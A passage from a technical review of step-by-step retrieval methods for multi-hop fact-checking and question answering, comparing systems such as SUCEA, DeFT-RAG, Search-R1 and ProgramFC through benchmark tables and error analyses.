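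The *Interstellar* claim would be harder for AFEV than the Barcelona one. AFEV gets a bridge entity from the reason it generates for an earlier sub-claim, but the *Interstellar* claim has no separate statement about who directed the film. GPT-3.5 might generate the single sub-claim "The director of *Interstellar* was born in Canada", which still needs two searches.

### Editing a sub-claim after the first search

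*SUCEA* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is designed to handle a failed first search. It splits the claim into sub-claims, rewrites each one to stand alone, and searches. A language model then edits each sub-claim based on the passages found, and SUCEA searches again with the edited version. Finally, the model picks the best passages from all the searches and gives a verdict.

One claim is that the novel *Sons and Lovers* was at first poorly received and was its writer's third novel. The claim doesn't name the writer, but the first search returns a page that identifies him as D. H. Lawrence. The model adds his name to the query, and the second search finds a passage about Lawrence's third novel.

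SUCEA's editing prompt lets the model fill in missing names, dates and places and replace unusual wording, using only information from the passages. The model is also told to correct false details, which a faithful decomposer must not do. The errors still reach the verifier, because SUCEA gives it the original claim and uses the edited text only for searching.

The main test used 200 claims from FoolMeTwice, a dataset from a game in which players write claims to fool one another. Liu and colleagues also used 358 claims from WiCE, but searched 21 million Wikipedia passages instead of the cited web articles. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with a word-matching retriever (TF-IDF) and an embedding retriever (Contriever).

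| Dataset and retriever | One search | Best rival that splits claims | SUCEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoolMeTwice, TF-IDF | 61.5% | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| FoolMeTwice, Contriever | 67.5% | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| WiCE, TF-IDF | 27.3% | 31.0% | 33.2% |
| WiCE, Contriever | 33.7% | 38.4% | 39.0% |

The WiCE scores are poor for every method. Of the 358 claims, 215 are partially supported, so always giving that label would score 60%. The search usually missed the gold evidence, probably because that evidence comes from web articles rather than Wikipedia.

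FoolMeTwice gives a clearer picture of which steps helped. This table shows how often at least one gold passage appeared in the top ten:

| Version | TF-IDF | Contriever |
|---|---|---|
| One search with the claim | 23.5% | 47.5% |
| Full SUCEA | 33.5% | 54.0% |
| Without splitting | 32.5% | 52.5% |
| Without editing | 26.0% | 53.0% |
| Editing without seeing the passages | 25.0% | 51.5% |

With word matching, most of the gain came from editing the sub-claim after the model had seen the first search's results. Rewriting it without those results was no better than leaving it unchanged. With embeddings, each step added only one to three points, or two to five claims out of 200, because an embedding retriever already handles some changes of wording.

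Liu and colleagues found invented information in 3 of the 50 edits they read. Among the failures they examined, some edits added facts from the model's memory, which misdirected the second search, and others copied in everything the passages contained. Most of the gain came in the first two rounds of editing, though later rounds still helped.

### Models trained to search

A prompt can tell a model how to search, but reinforcement learning teaches it which searches work, by having it try a task many times and making the more successful attempts more likely. *Search-R1* (2025) applies this to question answering. The model reasons, writes a query, reads the results and repeats until it gives an answer. Its reward depends on whether the final answer is right, so nobody has to write example searches for it to copy.

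*ReSearch* (2025) takes the same approach and places the queries and results inside the model's written reasoning, which serves as its memory. It trains the model with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. If two of four attempts earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 0.5, and training makes the two attempts above that average more likely.

The published scores are weak evidence about multi-hop search. *RLFactory* (2025) reproduced Search-R1 on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries that mostly need one document. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.421 after 23 hours on eight GPUs, and a newer 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.486 after five hours. The newer model also beat a 7-billion-parameter version of Search-R1, for which the paper gives 0.473 in a table and 0.429 in the text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of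 training, still used the 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 model as its baseline.

Several systems from 2026 change what the model keeps between searches. *From Verdict to Process* (2026) trains a fact-checking model in three stages. The model writes questions about the claim, answers each by searching, and gives a verdict. After answering each question, it saves the question and answer and deletes the rest of the search text to keep the context short. However, it writes all the questions before the first search, so a chain such as *Interstellar* to Nolan to London has to fit within the searches for a single question.

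*Harness-1* (2026) trains a general search agent. A separate program keeps the agent's records, including a list of up to 30 selected documents, and shows the model bridge entities to follow up. The model can run several queries at once, reread a document or check a statement against what it has found. It has at most 40 turns and stops by calling a tool that submits the list. Its instructions are to start finishing when its context is 75% full and to submit above 90%.

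*ToE* (2026) gives a fact-checking agent eight actions to choose from. One is to stop, and the other seven are kinds of search, including searches of Wikipedia, scientific papers, social media and fact-checking sites, and a search for evidence against the claim. The agent starts with fixed rules for the first eight claims, then keeps learning with GRPO as it works. *OpenFC* (2026) also trains models to fact-check with open search.

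The reward is harder to design for claims than for questions. A model that guesses "supported" or "refuted" will be right about half the time on a balanced dataset, and training would reinforce the useless searches that came before a lucky guess. A model is much less likely to guess the right answer to an open question such as "Where was Christopher Nolan born?"

### Sub-questions that stand alone

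Iterative methods still miss much of the evidence. Kang and Li (2026), in *DeFT-RAG*, tested four of them on MuSiQue, a multi-hop question-answering dataset. For three-hop questions, the language model received every passage it needed between 19% and 41% of the time. The collection had only 11,656 passages, so a search of all of Wikipedia would probably do worse.

They trace the failures to the number of jobs that one language model has to do, and describe four kinds of error:

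- **Planning:** a method that writes all its sub-questions in advance has to guess what it will find, and may leave out a step.
- **Dependency:** the method searches for a fact before it has found the name that the search needs.
- **Rewriting:** when an answer arrives, the model fails to put it into the next sub-question or puts in the wrong name.
- **Tracking:** the model loses a fact that is already somewhere in its long prompt.

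Suppose a system plans to search for "Who directed *Interstellar*?" and then "Where was #1 born?" If the model does not replace the placeholder "#1", the second search has no name to match. If it fills in Jonathan Nolan, who co-wrote the film, the search returns facts about the wrong person. Kang and Li give examples of these errors but do not count how often each occurs.

DeFT-RAG writes one sub-question at a time instead of planning them in advance. It bases each one on the original question and a table of the sub-questions and answers so far. Each sub-question has to name everything it asks about, so there are no placeholders to replace.

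Kang and Li trained a smaller model to answer yes-or-no questions with a probability, and the system uses it to make decisions. The small model first decides whether the ten passages retrieved for the original question are enough to answer it directly. If not, the system starts a loop. In each round, the small model selects the relevant passages, the main model answers the sub-question from them, and simple rules add the answer to the table. The loop stops when the small model puts the probability that the table is sufficient above 50%. If that doesn't happen within six rounds, the system answers from a wider search on the original question.

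The table below gives results with GPT-4o-mini. Accuracy and evidence are for MuSiQue, while tokens and median time per question are averages over three datasets. Self-Ask is the prompt by Press and colleagues described earlier. LogicRAG plans its sub-questions in advance, and Hi-Q rewrites its sub-questions as answers come in.

| Method | All evidence found, 3 hops | All evidence found, 4 hops | Accuracy | Input tokens | Time |
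|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 7% | 1% | 41.2% | 1,279 | 2.4 s |
| LogicRAG | 19% | 2% | 49.5% | 1,926 | 5.3 s |
| Hi-Q | 28% | 4% | 57.7% | 13,928 | 6.4 s |
| IRCoT | 37% | 7% | 51.0% | 9,775 | 4.6 s |
| Self-Ask | 41% | 14% | 50.0% | 6,140 | 6.8 s |
| DeFT-RAG | 46% | 18% | 62.9% | 1,569 | 9.9 s |

DeFT-RAG found the full evidence most often and was the most accurate, but its evidence was incomplete for more than half of the three-hop questions. It led Self-Ask in finding the full evidence by only five points on those questions, and Self-Ask did better on two-hop questions, at 83% against 76%. Hi-Q found the full evidence less often than IRCoT and Self-Ask but was more accurate than both, so finding more evidence did not guarantee a better answer.

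Part of the reason is that irrelevant passages reduce accuracy. On 92 MuSiQue questions that one search could answer, giving GPT-4o-mini ten passages instead of five raised the share with all the evidence present from 62% to 88%, but accuracy rose only from 62% to 63%. Keeping only the gold passages from those ten raised accuracy to 79%.

DeFT-RAG was the slowest method in the comparison, mostly because its small model ran on a single graphics processor and handled one request at a time. Replacing that model with a faster commercial one cut the median time to 5.0 seconds and changed accuracy by no more than about one point.

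The system can also reuse answers to self-contained sub-questions. Unlike "Who directed it?", "Who directed *Interstellar*?" means the same thing whichever claim or question prompted it. DeFT-RAG stores its answers and reuses one when the small model gives at least 80% confidence that a new sub-question has the same meaning as a stored one. On 1,000 MuSiQue questions, reuse answered 23.1% of sub-questions and reduced calls to the main model by 12.9%. Accuracy was 64.2% with reuse and 62.9% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The savings would probably be smaller on a set of unrelated claims.

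The main model does not always follow the instruction to write self-contained sub-questions. In one case it asked for the birth date of "the director of *Return to Cabin by the Lake*" before identifying the director, and got no answer. In a group of questions comparing two films through their directors, 38% of such nested sub-questions went unanswered, compared with 4% of those that asked for a single fact.

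The search can also stop too early. One question was when Barcelona signed the player people had compared Lionel Messi to. DeFT-RAG correctly identified Diego Maradona but then asked for his date of birth instead of the signing date, and the small model accepted the result as sufficient.

Kang and Li tested only questions, and a claim needs a different stopping rule. The search can stop for a question once the answer is in the table, but for a claim it can stop only when one part proves false or every part has support. The small model would therefore have to compare each answer with the claim after every round, and the Maradona case suggests that it could accept a related fact instead of the one the claim depends on.

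## Where step-by-step search succeeds and fails

The most detailed evidence on searching in rounds comes from question answering, not fact-checking. The search problem is much the same in both tasks, because a system has to find each bridge entity before it can write the next query. The accuracy figures carry over less well, because a verdict is easier to guess than a name or date. Missing evidence therefore probably lowers accuracy more in question answering than in fact-checking.

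### One search compared with several

*Search, Inspect, Fetch* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared one search with repeated searching, using the same 30-billion-parameter model throughout. Two of its test sets, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, draw on Wikipedia. The third, BrowseComp-Plus, has 830 much harder questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 web pages.

In the one-search version, the model answered directly from the results. In the others, it could take up to 100 steps and either received every result in full or read short excerpts and chose which pages to open. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with ranges covering different retrievers.

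| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 29.9–30.3 | 7.8–11.0 | 2.2–6.9 |
| Repeated search, every result in full | 39.9–42.4 | 20.5–20.9 | 13.0–13.6 |
| Repeated search, model chooses pages | 40.2–43.7 | 21.8–26.1 | 33.7–36.5 |

Repeated searching worked better on every dataset and helped most on the hardest questions. On BrowseComp-Plus, most of the gain depended on the model choosing what to read. With BM25 retrieval, giving the model every result in full more than doubled the text it read, from 68,000 to 142,000 tokens per question, and cut accuracy from 34.7% to 13.6%.

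Searching in rounds helps less when a single document contains the answer. *Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 120 questions about government archives from the Ming and Qing dynasties, each with one gold document. A fixed method wrote several queries at once and passed the best 15 passages to the model. In step-by-step search, the model wrote queries one after another, received five passages per search and decided when to stop. On a five-point quality scale, step-by-step search scored 4.21 and the fixed method 4.12, a difference that could be due to chance.

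Results on collections of PDFs are also mixed. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) tested models on 500 questions. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 78.6% with Google's built-in file search to 82.2% when it ran its own searches. GPT-5's rose much more, from 49.6% with OpenAI's file search to 77.7%. But on questions with evidence on several pages of one document, Gemini did worse when it ran its own searches (66.8% against 74.1%), though the gap was not much larger than the margin of error. The two methods also used different retrievers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of searching in rounds.

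Each extra round of search tends to add less than the one before. In *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini answer 175 questions from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites after one, two and three searches. The average quality of its answers across ten retrievers rose from 3.75 out of 5 to 4.08 and then 4.18.

Searching in rounds also changed which retrievers worked well. BM25 ranked last of the ten when it searched once with the original question, but sixth after three rounds. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the specific keywords in GPT-5-mini's follow-up queries. When another model wrote the queries, BM25 ranked eighth.

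### Can searching beat ideal evidence?

Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) report in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* that models did better with step-by-step search than when given all the gold evidence at once. Researchers often treat accuracy with gold evidence as the best a search system could achieve. They tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,186 chemistry questions that need one to four hops. The models answered from memory, from all the gold passages at once, or by searching up to five times. Each search returned ten passages, and the model wrote a partial answer before its next query.

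On average, the models answered 37% of the questions correctly from memory, 69% with the gold passages and 81% with step-by-step search. For 356 questions, no model found the answer from memory. That number fell to 73 with the gold passages and 21 with search, and 13 of those 21 questions needed four hops.

The comparison was uneven, however, because searching made the models write out their reasoning. When GPT-4o had the gold passages, its answers averaged only ten tokens, which left almost no room to work through a chain of facts. Astaraki and colleagues therefore gave three models the gold passages again and told them to reason step by step. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

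| Model | From memory | Gold passages | Gold passages, step by step | Step-by-step search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.3 | 56.3 | 78.1 | 82.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.5 | 68.1 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 39.8 | 73.3 | 83.2 | 86.1 |

The instruction cut the gap between gold passages and search from 25.6 points to 3.9 for GPT-4o, and from 16.4 to 3.0 and 12.8 to 2.9 for the two versions of Claude. Most of the apparent advantage of searching therefore came from the written reasoning.

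The remaining gap is 34 to 46 questions. Astaraki and colleagues attribute it to reading the evidence in stages. They point out that the standard version of Claude wrote more with the gold passages (910 tokens) than while searching (715), yet was less accurate. Too much text is an unlikely cause, since the gold passages for a four-hop question total only about 750 tokens. Alternatively, the searches may have found useful passages outside the gold set, such as a second text that states the same fact more clearly.

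Fact-checking scores with gold evidence may be too low for the same reason. Pan and colleagues gave FLAN-T5 every document it needed to check four-hop claims, but it still had to reach a verdict in a single step.

Searching also made some answers worse. Mistral Large solved 13.8% of the questions only by searching, but when it searched, it got about 11% wrong that it had answered correctly with the gold passages. On average, models that searched gave wrong answers to 6.7% of the questions they had answered correctly from memory. This share ranged from 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 14.1% for Mistral Large.

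### How a chain of searches breaks

Each chemistry question came with its correct chain of facts, so Astaraki and colleagues could compare every search with the steps it should have covered. The table's ranges run from the least to the most affected model, and the last column gives average accuracy with and without the failure.

| Failure | What happens | How often | Accuracy with and without it |
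|---|---|---|---|
| Missed hop | No search returns anything on one of the needed facts | 10–39% of runs | 49.2%, 77.9% |
| Lost entity | The next query drops a name that the model has just found | Up to 47% of second queries | – |
| Fixation on a near-miss | The searches settle on a similar but wrong substance | 11–24% of questions | 30.9%, 84.8% |
| Stopping too early | The model answers before it has enough evidence | 0–32% of runs | 61.5%, 74.2% |
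| Failed synthesis | The right answer is in the retrieved text, but the model gives another | 72–96% of wrong answers | – |

The rates for missed hops and early stopping come from multi-hop questions that a model could already answer from memory. Most of the other figures come from questions it could not answer that way. The accuracy figure for early stopping uses a slightly broader definition than the rate does. The accuracy gaps overstate the effect of search failures if hard questions cause both the failures and the wrong answers.

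Fixation on a near miss had the largest accuracy gap. In one example, the chain required phenoxyl compounds, but the search found chemically similar benzylic ones and kept following them. A fact-checker could make the same mistake with two people who share a name.

A lost entity is harder to interpret. The models dropped names most often in their second query. Astaraki and colleagues think the models were abandoning a weak first guess, but the drop rate alone can't show whether they did that or simply forgot the name.

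Failed synthesis accounts for 87% of wrong answers on average, but this category overlaps with the others and can include search failures, because it only requires the correct answer to appear somewhere in the retrieved text. Suppose a search for the *Interstellar* question returns ten biographies, including Nolan's, but nothing that names him as the director. The model cannot tell that London is the right birthplace, yet its wrong answer would count as failed synthesis. When Astaraki and colleagues counted only runs that had retrieved every hop, the rate was still 58.6%, so the models often failed to use complete evidence.

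### Evidence found and searches made

More searching does not necessarily find more evidence. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same search tool and all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions, with up to 128 turns per question. Human annotators had marked which documents were relevant to each question and which of those were gold documents, from which the answer could be worked out.

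| Model | Correct answers | Gold documents found | Median searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 33 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 21 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 22 |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 14 |

The most accurate model searched least, and the least accurate searched most. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with the share of relevant documents found, but only 0.16 with the amount of text in the model's context.

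These correlations are based on six data points, one per model. The 0.99 correlation barely changed when Liu, Zhu and colleagues resampled the questions, but that does not show whether it would hold for other models. All six are open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the results may not hold for closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Comparing models on the same question gives stronger evidence. On 366 questions where some models found a gold document and others did not, those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. Question difficulty cannot explain the gap because the questions were the same, but models that search well may also be better at reading what they find. The 2.2% rate also shows that the models could rarely answer these questions from memory.

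When models disagreed on an answer, those that got it right had run 14 fewer searches on average. Liu, Zhu and colleagues caution that a model may search longer because it isn't finding anything, so searching less wouldn't necessarily help.

All six models used the same retriever, so the differences in the evidence they found came mainly from their queries. Better queries could help the weaker models without any change to the retriever.

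### Retrieval gaps and utilization gaps

Liu, Zhu and colleagues call a wrong answer a *retrieval gap* if the model never found a gold document and a *utilization gap* if it found at least one. Better queries can fix retrieval gaps, while utilization gaps usually need better reading or checking. Retrieval gaps made up 52–64% of errors in five of the six models. They made up 48% in Kimi K2.6, although its accuracy was almost the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

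In most retrieval gaps (55–67%, depending on the model), the search had not found even a loosely relevant document. The queries had targeted the wrong material from the start, so rewording the last one would not have helped.

The split depends partly on how it treats two kinds of error:

- **Incomplete evidence.** A model that finds one of three gold documents falls on the utilization side, even if it needed the other two. Such cases made up 43% of gpt-oss-120b's utilization gaps, so its retrieval problems are larger than the split suggests.
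- **No answer.** A run that ends without an answer counts as an error. Excluding these runs lowers the share of retrieval gaps from 57% to 39% for Tongyi DeepResearch and from 48% to 24% for Kimi K2.6.

Even perfect retrieval would leave some errors. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the relevant documents directly, it answered 87.5% of the questions correctly.

Retrieval gaps were even more common on the live web. Liu, Zhu and colleagues ran four of the models on 200 questions with a commercial search engine, and retrieval gaps made up 68–88% of errors. The open web has no annotated documents, so a language model judged whether the evidence was sufficient.

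Wang and colleagues found that on BrowseComp-Plus, the search returned no gold page for 43–47% of all questions. On the Wikipedia-based HotpotQA and MuSiQue, the main problem was instead wrong answers after the model had opened a gold page, which accounted for 48–60% of questions. That figure is probably too high, because the scoring required an exact match and could reject a correct answer worded differently. It also counts cases where the model opened one gold page but still lacked another.

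Search failures also led in the PDF tests, which produced 3,273 errors across all the models that ran their own BM25 searches:

| Error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Never found the right document | 35.7% |
| Found the document but not the right page | 23.0% |
| Found the page but misread it | 28.8% |
| Gave no answer | 12.6% |

Search problems thus caused about 59% of the errors, but the mix of errors varied by model. GPT-4.1 Nano, the weakest model, gave no answer to 48% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to find the right document for only 4.0% of questions, and found the right page but misread it for 8.6%. For strong models, improving search further may help less than improving how they read the evidence.

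Claims checked against the open web are probably closer to BrowseComp-Plus, where finding the evidence is the main obstacle, than to the Wikipedia sets.

### Rounds that repeat, rescue and mislead

A long search can still leave part of a question unexplored. Zhao and colleagues used the BRIGHT-Pro benchmark, in which experts divided each Stack Exchange question into the points a good answer must cover. They read 175 search records and gave examples of recurring problems, but did not report how often each occurred.

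One user asked what the value 317 meant in the "EMXT" column of a US climate dataset, and how to download monthly data in bulk. The model ran seven searches, all about the first part. It correctly explained that EMXT means extreme maximum temperature, but never found the datasets suited to the second part. A system checking the *Interstellar* claim could likewise run several searches on Cameron and none on Nolan. If it judged the claim from that evidence alone, it might wrongly call the claim supported.

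Different queries can also keep returning the same documents. When asked whether animals or plants from different biological families have ever produced offspring together, the model ran twelve searches that returned five documents each, but only 28 of the 60 documents were distinct. The searches kept returning pages on human monogamy and close relatives of primates, and never covered two of the most important points.

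Later rounds help when the first search misses the gold document. For 18 of the 120 questions about the Taiwanese archives, the gold document appeared only after the first round. On those questions, step-by-step search scored 0.54 points higher than the fixed method.

The largest such improvement involved an edict relayed on the ninth day of the fifth month. The system had split the relevant document into two passages. The fixed method, which kept only one passage per document, kept the wrong one and reported that no such record existed. The step-by-step system found the same unhelpful passage on its third search, but then put the date back into its query and found the other passage on the fourth. It scored 5.00, against 1.00 for the fixed method.

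The same freedom can lead a search to the wrong answer. Another question was how much customs revenue had actually reached Fujian province, and the correct answer was 340,000 taels of silver after deductions. The model's second query was for the total allocated instead, and it returned a later, separate transfer. The model added three transfers together, answered 1.1 million taels and stopped because the documents supported each figure. The fixed method found the right figure and scored 4.75, while the step-by-step search scored 2.00.

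Across the whole test, step-by-step search scored higher on 41 questions, the fixed method scored higher on 44, and they tied on 35. Chen and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 compare the two answers and their evidence and choose the better answer. This raised the average score from 4.21 to 4.36 but required running both systems on every question.

### Does changing the query help?

In the PDF tests, models that changed their queries more between searches tended to be more accurate. Chen and colleagues also found that successive queries in step-by-step search shared fewer words when the method won than when it lost.

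Liu, Zhu and colleagues found no clear link between accuracy and the share of queries that took a completely new direction. Kimi K2.6 changed direction in 70% of its queries and GLM 5.1 in 48%, yet GLM was more accurate. Near-identical queries were a clearer sign of low accuracy. They made up 5.0% of the moves by gpt-oss-120b, the least accurate model, and at most 1.5% of the moves by any other model.

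Following a single lead works if that lead is right, but otherwise a model needs to try others. One question asked for the state bird of a US state, identified by clues such as the height of its capitol building and its border with a region of a neighbouring country. GLM 5.1 misread the border clue, settled on Uttarakhand in India, made the remaining clues fit and answered the Himalayan monal. Kimi K2.6 tested one state after another until it reached Idaho, whose bird is the mountain bluebird. The two models used almost the same number of searches.

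On another question, Kimi ran 90 searches on different guesses without finding the author of an article, while GLM identified the author and answered correctly using 37 searches. Of all 830 questions, GLM correctly answered 109 that Kimi got wrong, and Kimi correctly answered 68 that GLM got wrong.

### Stopping too early and too late

In the chemistry tests, stopping too early lowered accuracy more than stopping too late. Models were right 74.2% of the time when they stopped at the right point, 73.2% when they kept searching after they had enough evidence, and 61.5% when they answered before they had enough. Extra searches therefore mostly wasted time and money.

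GPT-5 was the most likely to stop early. On 32% of the multi-hop questions that it could already answer from memory, it stopped after the one compulsory search with a needed fact still missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never did so. Stopping early can be efficient when the model's memory is right, but a fact-checker also has to show the evidence for its verdict.

Stopping late was the more visible problem on BrowseComp-Plus. Between 78% and 94% of searches, depending on the model, added no new relevant document. Roughly half of the useful evidence the models found in their first 25 searches came from the first five. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as those that ended in a correct one.

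Liu, Zhu and colleagues estimate that a limit of 20 searches would preserve 86–92% of each model's correct answers. This assumes that a model stopped early would give the same answer it gave later, so the real loss could be larger. The limit would not fix most wrong answers, because in 48–64% of runs with wrong answers the model never found a gold document. A limit would save money and might prevent some runs from overflowing the model's context. Tongyi DeepResearch gave no answer to 38% of the questions, mostly because search results had filled its context window.

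Models also seem to search less efficiently than people. In the PDF tests, people and Gemini 3 Pro used the same BM25 search tool and each answered 82.2% of the questions correctly. With only one search, people got about 50% right and Gemini about 12%. People changed their approach sooner when a search failed, while the models often made small changes to the same query.

Every question in these tests has an answer, so a model that gives up is always wrong. But the claim-checking datasets FEVER and FEVEROUS include the label "not enough information", so giving up can be the correct verdict. The system then has to decide whether the evidence is missing or its queries were poor. The BrowseComp-Plus results suggest that poor queries cause many failed searches.

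## Reasoning programs that run the sub-tasks in order

A model that chooses each search after reading the last result can lose track of part of the claim or stop too soon. A *reasoning program* instead lists all the sub-tasks in order before the first search. The list is written like code, and its last step returns the verdict. Researchers still compare new designs with ProgramFC (Pan et al., 2023), the source of the *Interstellar* example.

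### How a program checks a claim

In ProgramFC, a planner writes the program and an interpreter runs it. Each step has a function, an argument for that function, and a variable that stores the result. There are three functions:

- `Question` takes a question and returns a short answer.
- `Verify` takes a simple statement and returns true or false.
- `Predict` combines earlier results with "and", "or" and "not", and returns the verdict.

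With slightly shortened wording, the program for the *Interstellar* claim is:

```
fact_1   = Verify("James Cameron was born in Canada")
director = Question("Who directed Interstellar?")
fact_2   = Verify("{director} was born in Canada")
label    = Predict(fact_1 and fact_2)
```

The interpreter runs the steps from top to bottom:

| Step | What the interpreter runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verify: James Cameron was born in Canada | True |
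| 2 | Question: Who directed *Interstellar*? | Christopher Nolan |
| 3 | Verify: Christopher Nolan was born in Canada | False |
| 4 | Predict: true and false | False |

Before step 3, the interpreter replaces `{director}` with the stored answer, so the third search contains Nolan's name even though the plan is fixed. Because the interpreter substitutes text, it can't leave a placeholder unfilled, which is one of the errors Kang and Li describe in systems where a language model does the rewriting. It can still insert a wrong name if step 2 returns one.

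With open search, each `Question` or `Verify` step runs its own BM25 search, and FLAN-T5 answers from the top ten paragraphs. `Predict` only does logic, so it needs no model.

The planner was Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code. Its prompt contained a short instruction, 20 claims with handwritten programs, and the new claim. The *Interstellar* program is one of these examples, so it shows the intended format, not how well Codex plans for a new claim.

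Codex can write a different program each time it receives the same claim, so ProgramFC can run five programs and return the majority verdict. If each program were right 60% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 68% of the time. In the experiments, five programs scored on average only about one point higher than one. The programs share a planner, a verifier and a document collection, so they probably often make the same mistake.

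### Programs compared with a direct verdict

Pan and colleagues compared ProgramFC with the same FLAN-T5 model judging the whole claim in one step. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

| Claims | Evidence | FLAN-T5 directly | One program | Five programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoVer, two hops | Gold | 73.69 | 74.10 | 75.65 |
| HoVer, two hops | Open search | 69.02 | 69.36 | 70.30 |
| HoVer, three hops | Gold | 65.66 | 66.13 | 68.48 |
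| HoVer, three hops | Open search | 60.23 | 60.63 | 63.43 |
| HoVer, four hops | Gold | 58.08 | 65.69 | 66.75 |
| HoVer, four hops | Open search | 55.42 | 59.16 | 57.74 |
| FEVEROUS-S | Gold | 90.81 | 91.77 | 92.69 |
| FEVEROUS-S | Open search | 63.73 | 67.80 | 68.06 |

On two-hop and three-hop claims, a single program scored less than half a point above the direct verdict, so most of the gain there came from the vote. Splitting the claim made a clear difference on four-hop claims, where a single program added 7.6 points with gold evidence and 3.7 with open search, though the vote lowered the score with open search.

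ProgramFC, with either one program or five, had the highest score of the systems tested in seven of the eight settings. The exception was two-hop claims with gold evidence, where DeBERTaV3-NLI scored highest at 77.22. That model had already been trained on about 885,000 examples of judging whether one text supports another, which is close to what checking a two-hop claim requires once the evidence is given. Its score fell to 60.49 on four-hop claims.

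Every system in the comparison was given only 20 examples from the dataset being tested, which favours methods that need little training. With open search, ProgramFC's scores on HoVer average about 64, while the BERT verifier that Jiang and colleagues trained on the full dataset reached 73.7% accuracy on a different set of HoVer claims.

The program improved the search more than it improved the verdicts. On four-hop claims, taking the ten best paragraphs from all the steps gave a recall@10 37.1% higher than a single search with the claim. Macro-F1 for the verdicts rose by only two to four points.

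Programs also reduce the verifier's work. With gold evidence on four-hop claims, an 80-million-parameter FLAN-T5 model following programs scored about as well as an 11-billion-parameter one judging claims directly. But Codex still had to write the programs, and ProgramFC took four to five times as long as having FLAN-T5 judge claims directly.

In *GraphCheck*, Jeon and Lee (2025) later reran ProgramFC on the same 4,000 HoVer claims, with GPT-4o as the planner and a 3-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 for the other steps, and got less favourable results.

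| HoVer claims | Open search: directly | Open search: five programs | Gold added: directly | Gold added: five programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 73.24 | 70.29 | 77.59 | 70.73 |
| Three hops | 61.29 | 61.82 | 66.82 | 65.50 |
| Four hops | 59.74 | 60.19 | 63.22 | 63.79 |

The programs led by about half a point in three of the six comparisons and trailed by one to seven points in the others. With open search, the direct verdict scored about four points higher on two-hop and four-hop claims than in the original experiment. This may be because FLAN-T5 was given five passages per claim instead of ten, so its input contained less irrelevant text. The programs' advantage over a direct verdict therefore seems to depend on how well researchers set up the direct verdict.

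### Errors in the program and errors in running it

A program can fail because the plan is wrong or because a step returns the wrong result. To separate the two, Pan and colleagues had annotators examine 300 HoVer claims that ProgramFC got wrong, 100 for each number of hops.

| What went wrong | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program broke the grammar and could not run | 0% | 0% | 0% |
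| A step had a wrong or missing argument or variable | 8% | 20% | 18% |
| The steps had the wrong structure | 19% | 13% | 57% |
| A step called the wrong function | 2% | 5% | 2% |
| The program was right but a step returned a wrong result | 71% | 62% | 23% |

Faulty programs thus caused 29% of the wrong verdicts on two-hop claims and 77% of those on four-hop claims. Going by the open-search scores, about 30% of two-hop verdicts and 42% of four-hop verdicts were wrong. Claims with both a faulty program and a wrong verdict would then make up about 9% of all two-hop claims and 32% of all four-hop claims.

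When a faulty program also returned a wrong answer at some step, the annotators classified the error under the faulty program. The fall in the last row therefore does not mean that FLAN-T5 answered the steps of four-hop programs more accurately.

Some errors involve a single word. For the claim that *Bitter Jester* and *The Future of Food* are not both documentaries about food, Codex wrote a `Verify` step for each film and joined the results with "and", which tests whether both are. The last step should have been `not (fact_1 and fact_2)`. Without the "not", the program returns the wrong verdict even if every search succeeds.

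Structural errors are harder to spot. Another claim is that Emery, a ghost town, is in the same state as the Edison Local School District and is near the city that lies close to the Ohio Turnpike. The program, again with shortened wording, was:

```
state_1 = Question("Which state is Emery in?")
state_2 = Question("Which state is Edison Local School District in?")
fact_1  = Verify("{state_1} and {state_2} are the same state")
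fact_2  = Verify("Emery is a ghost town")
city_1  = Question("Which city is near Emery?")
city_2  = Question("Which city is close to the Ohio Turnpike?")
fact_3  = Verify("{city_1} is near {city_2}")
label   = Predict(fact_1 and fact_2 and fact_3)
```

The claim says that Emery is near the city by the highway (`city_2`), but `fact_3` checks whether `city_1`, a city near Emery, is near `city_2`. If both questions return Toledo, the step checks whether Toledo is near Toledo. If they return different cities, those cities could be close together even though Emery is not near `city_2`. The correct step is `Verify("Emery is near {city_2}")`, which also makes the question about `city_1` unnecessary.

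Even the corrected program could fail, because a highway of 241 miles passes close to many cities. `Question` returns only one of them, and it may not be the one the claim refers to. The program cannot try another city, whereas a search loop could.

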